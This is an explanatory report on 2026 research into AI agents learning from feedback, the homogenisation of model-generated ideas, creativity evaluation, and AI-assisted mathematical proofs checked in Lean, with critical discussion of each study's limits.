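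| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, up to two | All five levels passed, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% of tasks |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
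| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The second submission raised the share of levels passed for 16 of the 17 combinations of model and harness, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. The harness mattered about as much as the model. With two submissions, the six models that ran in both harnesses passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Newer models weren't always better. In Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

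Opus 5 had the best score, 47.7%, but this understates how well it did on the levels it reached, because every level after a failed one also counts as a failure. It reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of them (76%). It had more trouble sustaining this through a whole task, and completed only 28 of the 120 tasks.

Another model graded the work, and on a sample its judgements of individual items agreed with human judgements 96.9% of the time. But passing a level requires every item, so even a low error rate can fail good work. If the grader wrongly rejected 3.1% of satisfied items at random, flawless work on a 19-item checklist would pass only about 55% of the time. The true effect must be smaller, since Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels with a single submission. Grading errors may still explain some failures at later levels, where the checklists are longer.

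A more basic problem is that the score doesn't isolate learning. An agent can pass a level because it learned something earlier, or because it would have been good enough anyway. Zhao and colleagues say that resetting the agent's memory before every task would show how much the retained knowledge contributes, but they didn't include such a run. They also report no scores for people, so we can't tell whether 47.7% is far below what a competent newcomer to these jobs would achieve. The exam didn't test GPT-6 Astra, but it does show that leading agents of mid-2026 often failed to complete a connected series of professional assignments.

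### Learning from feedback in use

Tablan and colleagues compared agents with and without memory on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank with about 700 policy documents. Every agent could search the documents, and each task came up four times. After a conversation, one agent with memory was told only whether it had succeeded. Another was also given the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. Both wrote short rules for later use, while the agent without memory started from scratch each time.

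With the open model Mistral Large, learning from success or failure alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the agent without memory, and learning from corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also let the agent solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also did better with the notes the other had written.

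This is good evidence that an agent can learn from ordinary feedback without any change to its weights. But the agents improved on the same 97 tasks they had received feedback on. After a correction, an agent mainly had to recognise the task and recall the solution, which is much easier than applying a lesson to a new kind of request. The feedback was also always correct, unlike much of what a real customer-service agent hears. The authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

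Fan and colleagues' experiment is closer to real learning in this respect, because later tasks in a series were related to earlier ones but not the same. KEEL had no advantage over the simpler method on the first task of a series, before there were any notes. It did better at every later position they compared.

### Sleep phases and sample efficiency

In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a transformer learn more from each token in its prompt. A transformer stores a set of numbers for each token it reads and uses them to predict later tokens. In their design, the model pauses after every 256 tokens for what they call sleep, when it runs the same network over those tokens one or three more times to refine the stored numbers.

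They trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and tested them on software published after the training data. With one extra pass, a model needed 2.10 times fewer tokens of preceding code to predict the next stretch as well as a model without sleep. With three extra passes, it needed 2.39 times fewer, or just under 7,000 tokens compared with 16,000 for the model without sleep. The models with sleep did slightly worse at the start of a text but better after they had read more of it.

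The pauses barely slow down writing, but three extra passes roughly quadruple both the training computation and the time it takes to read a prompt. Part of the gain may come from the extra training computation, which the ordinary model didn't get. Sleep improves the inner loop but, despite its name, doesn't store anything for the next session.

Lee and colleagues contrast this with how little language people need. They cite an estimate, which they call generous, that a person meets at most 1.4 billion tokens in ten years. Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from 2024, trained on 12 trillion, about 8,600 times as many. The comparison is uneven because a child also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns from text on far more subjects than any child encounters. Still, these differences would have to be enormous to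 explain the whole gap.

New tasks allow fairer comparisons because people and models can receive the same material, but the results are mixed. Lee and colleagues write that models still fall substantially short of people when they learn from the prompt. But GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on most ARC-AGI-3 levels.

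## Idea generation and its diversity

A request for a slogan or a story has many good answers, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, which has one set of rules to find. A model can therefore respond well every time and still give almost the same answer to everyone who asks.

### New to whom, and new in what way

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. If a schoolgirl writes a poem comparing time to a river and has never seen the comparison before, the idea is new to her, even though poets have used it for thousands of years.

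Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. The girl might combine two familiar ideas by describing time as a pickpocket. She might explore what the rules of the haiku allow and find a poem whose lines also make sense in reverse order. Or she might change the rules and count seconds of silence instead of syllables, which makes a new kind of poem possible. She need not be the first in history to do any of these.

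In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) think their experiments on design ideas tend to confirm the common view that LLMs can combine and explore but can't change the rules. But they measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, which doesn't show whether an idea changed any rules. By that measure, the pickpocket haiku could easily be further from the river haiku than the silent haiku is.

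### How a model picks an idea

An LLM has no separate step for choosing an idea. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For example, after "Time is a", the model might give "river" a probability of 0.5, "thief" 0.3 and "weaver" 0.2, and a single draw may settle the whole metaphor.

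Training on people's ratings changes these numbers. Developers typically reward the model for answers that people would rate highly and penalise it for moving far from its original probabilities. If pᵢ is the original probability of idea i, rᵢ its rating and β the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to pᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β). Now suppose raters also favour the typical, so that each rating is the idea's quality plus a bonus of α ln pᵢ. For ideas of equal quality, the new probability is

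pᵢ^γ / (p₁^γ + p₂^γ + p₃^γ), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α equals β, the power γ is 2. Squaring the original probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The model now picks the river about two times in three, although the raters consider all three ideas equally good. The chance that two users get the same metaphor rises from 38% to 50%.

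Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this preference for familiar text is a major cause of mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few favourites. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), because the bias comes from people's actual preferences rather than measurement error. The paper also says narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models give answers that are too varied. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that variation is valuable in brainstorming but usually an error when someone asks for a fact.

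### Creativity tests

Psychologists often test creativity with the alternative uses task, in which test-takers list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a shoe. In another standard test, the divergent association task, they list words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and a program scores how far apart the meanings are.

Models do well on both, but comparisons with people give conflicting results. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Hubert and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave more original and elaborate answers than people. In 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses on the word task and found people slightly ahead on average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues put models above the average person but below the most creative groups. They also found the word "ocean"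 in more than 90% of the models' answers. "Ocean" may be an excellent choice for any one list, and because the test scores each list separately, repeating it across lists doesn't lower the score.

There are good reasons to doubt that these scores mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, note that nobody has proved that such tests predict creativity even in people. To think of ten unrelated words, a person must get past the first associations that come to mind. An LLM has learned from trillions of tokens which words occur together, so the task may be easy for it for reasons that have little to do with having good ideas.

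Models may also have seen the tests and many published answers in training. Carichon and colleagues found that models produced more ideas on traditional creativity tasks than on other briefs, but the ideas were less novel and less varied. They suspect that familiarity pulls the models towards learned patterns. If so, seeing the tests in training could lower a model's originality as well as inflate its score.

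### Similar answers within and across models

The best-known evidence of homogenisation comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which won a Best Paper Award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for close study. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

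When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

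Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they score far higher even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

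They also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

This corrects the description of two clusters, but it hardly helps a user who wants a fresh metaphor. A more damaging criticism is that time was a favourable example, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and describes the clusters as prominent regions of a two-dimensional picture.

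### Models compared with people

Neither paper compares models with people answering the same requests. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, do. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks with human answers: 87 very short stories, 3,047 alternative uses from 109 people, and 659 smartphone slogans from 95 people. If κ is the average similarity between two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, their diversity ratio is

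ρ = (1 − κ_model)/(1 − κ_people).

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. All nine combinations of model and task fell clearly below 1, from 0.18 for GPT-5.4's slogans to 0.67 for Claude's. This is much stronger evidence of homogenisation than a high similarity score alone. The comparison may still favour people somewhat, because people's later ideas are often more unusual than their first. Each person wrote about seven slogans, and the analysis drew one of them at random, while the model gave only one per request.

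The ratio also depends on what counts as similar. When Azad and Baten counted two answers as similar only if they proposed the same use for an object, Gemini's ratio rose from 0.65 to 0.94. Even a ratio this close to 1 can hide a lot of repetition. If two people proposed the same use 2% of the time, a ratio of 0.94 would mean Gemini repeated itself about 8% of the time, or four times as often.

### Three years of models

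In August 2026, Patel and colleagues examined whether the similarity between different providers' models had changed over time. They gave 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026, the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and an alternative uses task with ten objects. Each model answered each prompt once at the same settings. The researchers sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different providers' models within each period.

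| Test | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last | Average change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Open-ended requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Both trends are towards greater similarity. To keep families with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, and the slope was negative every time. The lack of a human baseline matters less here because the comparison is between newer and older models on the same prompts.

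The size of the decline is less certain. It is very small on the open-ended requests. It is substantial on the alternative uses task, but that result is based on ten objects, and the 1,000 repetitions varied the models, not the objects. The analysis also turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding. If newer models format their lists more alike, the distance between embeddings could shrink even if the uses differ as much as before.

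Patel and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that LLMs are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. The distance between models' answers would also have fallen if every provider's model had improved and learned to give the same excellent answer.

### One good idea or many different ones

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), which Patel and colleagues describe, readers judged stories by writers with access to AI ideas to be more creative and better written than stories by writers working alone, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Someone who needs a single birthday poem cares about its quality and may never notice that thousands of others received a similar one. Similarity is a bigger problem for an advertising agency, which wants a slogan that its competitors don't have.

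Diversity can also improve quality when people choose the best of many ideas. Suppose each distinct idea has a 5% chance of being excellent. If twenty answers contain twenty distinct ideas, the chance that at least one is excellent is 64%. If they contain only three distinct ideas, the chance is 14%. This matters for research, although a research idea also has to work when someone carries it out.

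Azad and Baten model what repetition costs a user whose competitors draw on the same model. If X others use it and Δ is the excess similarity, κ_model − κ_people, the user loses a share of the value of being distinctive equal to

1 − exp(−XΔ).

For GPT-5.4's stories, Δ is 0.186, so the loss is 17% with one other user and 84% with ten. These percentages are only illustrative, because the formula treats a difference in average similarity as the chance that one answer makes another redundant, and nobody has checked whether readers or customers react that way.

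### Ways to get more varied ideas

The simplest remedy is a higher sampling temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalises, so a temperature of 2 exactly undoes squaring. In the time example, it would restore the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

But the program applies the temperature to every token, including those that don't affect the choice of idea. Suppose each of the next 50 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake at a temperature of 1. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 5%, and it rises to 79% at a temperature of 2. Users can therefore raise the temperature only a little before the text becomes incoherent. Azad and Baten found that the highest temperature they tried, which was 1.0 for Claude and 1.3 for the other two models, gave more varied answers than the lowest in all nine combinations, but raising the temperature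 did not bring any of the nine to human diversity.

Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which keeps the text coherent by dropping any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. The share of cases with an average similarity above 0.8 fell only from 79% to about 61%. They concluded that changes to training are also needed, so that users get variety by default. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase diversity, and that its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. In their own tests, changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

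In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers with their probabilities in one reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, then picking one at random. Repeating the most likely joke five times would be a poor answer to that request, so the model has to include others.

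Verbalized sampling probably gets most of its diversity from requesting many answers in a single reply, and the probabilities it asks for may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the baseline prompt just asked for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers under the baseline and 78% under the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

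Giving the models different personalities worked better than changing the temperature. Azad and Baten wrote 32 personality profiles and had the models answer as each in turn, at a temperature of 1. The table shows the diversity ratio before and after.

| Model | Stories | Slogans | Alternative uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 → 0.62 | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.31 → 0.74 |
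| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.93 | 0.65 → 0.77 |

The slogans were almost as diverse as those written by humans, so the model can produce more varied answers than it does by default. The stories remained much less diverse than human ones. Azad and Baten didn't rate the quality of the new answers, and the method only helps across many users if different users get different personalities.

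Carichon and colleagues tested whether prompting can reduce fixation, the tendency to stay with familiar solutions. They wrote 81 design briefs, such as one for an irrigation system, and made variants with traditional, unusual or surprising adjectives. They combined these with 25 prompts: two plain controls, 19 based on human creativity methods, and four written for AI. Some of the prompts written for AI instructed the model to sort its first ideas into categories and then look outside them. They ran the prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

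Surprising adjectives made the ideas more novel but less varied within each list, and negative adjectives made them more novel still. Short prompts demanding wild or unconventional ideas generally did better than prompts with elaborate step-by-step methods. Novelty here means distance from the ideas that the control prompts produced for the plain brief. Adding a strange adjective changes the brief, so some of that distance is automatic.

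Even with these prompts, the five models' ideas stayed similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Carichon and colleagues conclude that prompting changes which ideas a model produces within a shared range but doesn't take it beyond that range. The overlap looks real, but they had no human answers for comparison, and a group of human designers might also favour digital technology. Training may widen the range further. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the training data or reward novelty and surprise directly.

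### Automatic judges of creativity

Rewarding a model for creativity during training requires a judge that can rate millions of answers. Tutone and colleagues tested automatic judges on 100 stories by people and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. People and an open LLM rated every story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without being told who had written it.

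People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM judge's averages were 4.90 and 5.00, a gap of about the same size, but it gave every AI story the maximum score, so its scores didn't separate dull AI stories from brilliant ones. Its bias is clearer on novelty, where it scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human ones, compared with only 0.15 points for people. On surprise, people scored the human stories slightly higher, while the LLM judge scored the AI stories higher.

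The judge did little better at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 is perfect agreement. Simple formulas were no better. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, correlated at only 0.07 with people's creativity ratings across all 200 stories. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge and one kind of story, so a stronger model might do better.

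People also disagree about creative work, so any single score is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that LLM judges and reward models matched those ratings less well where people's tastes differed. A developer who trains a model on such a judge's scores could reinforce the judge's taste while improving the model's skill.

A judge that scores stories one at a time would miss repetition, even if its scores were perfect. It would give a hundred copies of one excellent story a higher average score than a hundred different stories that were each slightly worse. To reward diversity, a developer has to score the stories as a set.

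## Discovery by proposing and testing

Having twenty distinct ideas is better than having three only if someone can find out which ones work. Researchers do this in a loop. They choose a problem, propose a solution, test it, select what is worth keeping and revise it before the next test.

Autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, runs a minimal version of the loop. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*. The program starts with code that trains an LLM. In each round, an agent proposes a change and edits the code, and a training run with a fixed amount of computing produces a score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change for the next round. Otherwise, it discards the change. The agent runs the loop on its own, but Karpathy chose the problem and the score.

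OpenAI ran a much larger loop in September 2026, with people involved in more of the steps. The problem was whether a smoothly moving fluid, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers gave an unreleased model all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof.

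Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about a fluid without viscosity. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the solution to the easier problem. They also used OpenAI's tool Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof 88 hours after the start. The agents proposed the ideas, while people chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the effort.

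### Why the checker matters

An AI system can make so many attempts that it doesn't have to succeed often. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 attempts. But somebody still has to separate the correct results from the wrong ones. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result and 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 5 correct results and 50 wrong ones, so only about 9% of what it accepts is correct. More attempts won't improve that percentage, because they add correct and wrong results in the same proportion.

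For 90% of accepted results to be correct, the checker could accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong results. Adding a second checker with the same 1% error rate would also be enough if the two made their mistakes independently, but two models trained on similar text may well miss the same mistake. Better proposals also help. If one attempt in ten were correct, about 92% of the results the original checker accepted would be correct.

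### What a proof in Lean settles

Mathematicians have an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its core program, the kernel, rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so it almost never accepts an invalid proof. But the kernel only checks the proof against the statement in the file, which may not be what the mathematician meant to prove.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. One obvious way to write this in Lean uses a number type that includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

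*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions from Buzzard's post: whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Software can largely answer the last three, but the first usually needs an expert and can take a lot of work. For example, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

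Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues online. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had actually found existing solutions in the literature, which was useful but wasn't a mathematical discovery.

### Cycles and Erdős problems

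The first of 2026's major results to come with a full prompt was a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is that in any network of points joined by edges, if no single edge is the only link between two parts of the network, some collection of closed loops uses every edge exactly twice. The outlines of a cube's six faces are one such collection, because each edge borders two faces.

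The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* says that the model took just under an hour, using 64 subagents in parallel. OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* shows that people selected the problem, defined its terms and asked for a complete resolution. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. His expert reading of the argument is valuable evidence but not a formal check.

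Companies usually announce their successes without saying how often they failed. After OpenAI presented ten results from GPT-6 Astra in August, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed the number of failures. The article called for a set of open problems, chosen in advance, on which every failure would count.

Epoch AI published such a set, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), on 1 September. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered both significant and difficult. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

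Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and it solved three more problems, for a total of five. All its attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run alone. The pattern of successes suggests that some attempts had a better chance than others. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It also made 172 attempts on problems it never solved, so trying again was not enough for some problems.

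The score also understates what the models can do in ordinary mathematical prose, because every solution has to be in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of that code proved a known result that the written version could cite.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 originally open problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. These outside solutions don't count towards the benchmark score because they were found without a fixed budget.

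### 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October and contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried, and special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Most results took a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

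By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals is a small number, but more proofs may be wrong, because few people had had time to read the manuscripts. Some proofs also rely on others. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results in the release. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the final theorem's proof would have an 86% chance of being sound.

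The Lean code gives much stronger support, but only for part of the release. Leech and colleagues count complete certificates for 42% of the problems. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that 290 theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail, but nobody had yet run them systematically.

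### Three Millennium problems

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resolves one of the official versions of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours, but on 6 October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

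Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably right, but the Lean check is no evidence that the written argument is correct. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result that involves no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says nobody outside the team had yet checked it.

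The argument over the Yang–Mills problem is about what the proved statement means. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, and solving the prize problem requires proving that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a further property, the mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of existence on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The committee published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which it doesn't claim to fully understand.

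Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that, under the official description, proving this weak kind of existence is not enough unless the proof also establishes other properties. His objection concerns the gap between the theorem and OpenAI's description of it, so it would hold even if all the code were correct.

The Riemann hypothesis has the strongest verification of the three. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2, which determines how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude and which runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

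The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematics library). Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several proof checkers in different programming languages also accepted the proof. A bug in any one of them is therefore an unlikely explanation. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided about the prize.

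### Research without a proof checker

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, and expert opinion is a much less reliable test. In a study of more than 100 researchers in language processing, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered an LLM's research ideas more novel than people's, though slightly less feasible. A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged the finished projects.

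The scores of the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which closed the original gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The LLM was a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for current ones. But it shows that a panel judging proposals on paper can be unreliable, since an idea can look original partly because nobody has yet discovered why it fails.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested whether agents could carry research through to the end. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors still rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a general failure rate, and authors may be especially demanding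 about their own questions.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, people chose the system and supplied some of the evidence. Judging Claude's contribution would require a dated record of what the group already knew and what Claude added.

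### Which kind of novelty helps

Zhao and colleagues used autoresearch to test whether models that try more original changes do better research. They ran six models for 100 rounds each and measured novelty in several ways. For example, if an agent has already changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and then tries another value, the exact change is new but the direction isn't. If it changes the learning rate and the batch size together for the first time, the combination of variables is new as well.

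| Model | Changes kept | Exact change new | Combination of variables new | Same variables as in the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22% | 96% | 48% | 16 rounds |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24% | 96% | 42% | 22 rounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 91% | 40% | 21 rounds |
| GLM-5.2 | 23% | 90% | 39% | 24 rounds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 84% | 31% | 9 rounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 96% | 22% | 64 rounds |

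Almost every change was new in its exact form, so the share of new changes barely differed between models. The models differed much more in how often they tried new combinations of variables. GPT-5.5 mostly stayed with the variables it had just changed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept switching back to ones it had tried earlier.

Models that tried more new combinations tended to improve the training program more, with a correlation of 0.79, but with only six models this isn't statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.063). New combinations made up 37% of the rounds but produced 63% of the total improvement. Part of that difference may be due to timing, because most models tried more new combinations early in the run, when changes may bring larger gains because the program still has obvious weaknesses. An experiment in which some agents were told to explore new combinations throughout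 the run would separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of timing.

The study also counted ideas as departing from existing knowledge if the model didn't attribute them to a specific source in its reasoning, and 85–94% qualified. This is weak evidence that no one had proposed them before, since a model can reuse a published idea without naming its source.

### Ideas that change the rules

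Sceptics are most confident that current AI falls short on Boden's third route to a new idea, changing the rules. In his position paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, Tom Zahavy argues that scientific invention requires a leap from observations to a new explanatory hypothesis, and that induction and deduction alone can't produce that leap.

Verified proofs don't directly refute this, because a finished proof consists entirely of deductions. But finding one can require much invention. The problem doesn't determine which intermediate results or constructions to try, and deduction only confirms a guess after it has been made. Zahavy would therefore need to explain why inventing a hypothesis in physics involves a leap but inventing a construction in mathematics doesn't.

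A concept or method would convincingly count as a rule-changing idea if established approaches didn't offer it, it came from the model rather than its users, and other researchers then found it useful for different problems. Most of the celebrated results don't clearly meet this standard. The approach behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s, so the proof looks more like the result of extraordinary persistence than of a new way of thinking.

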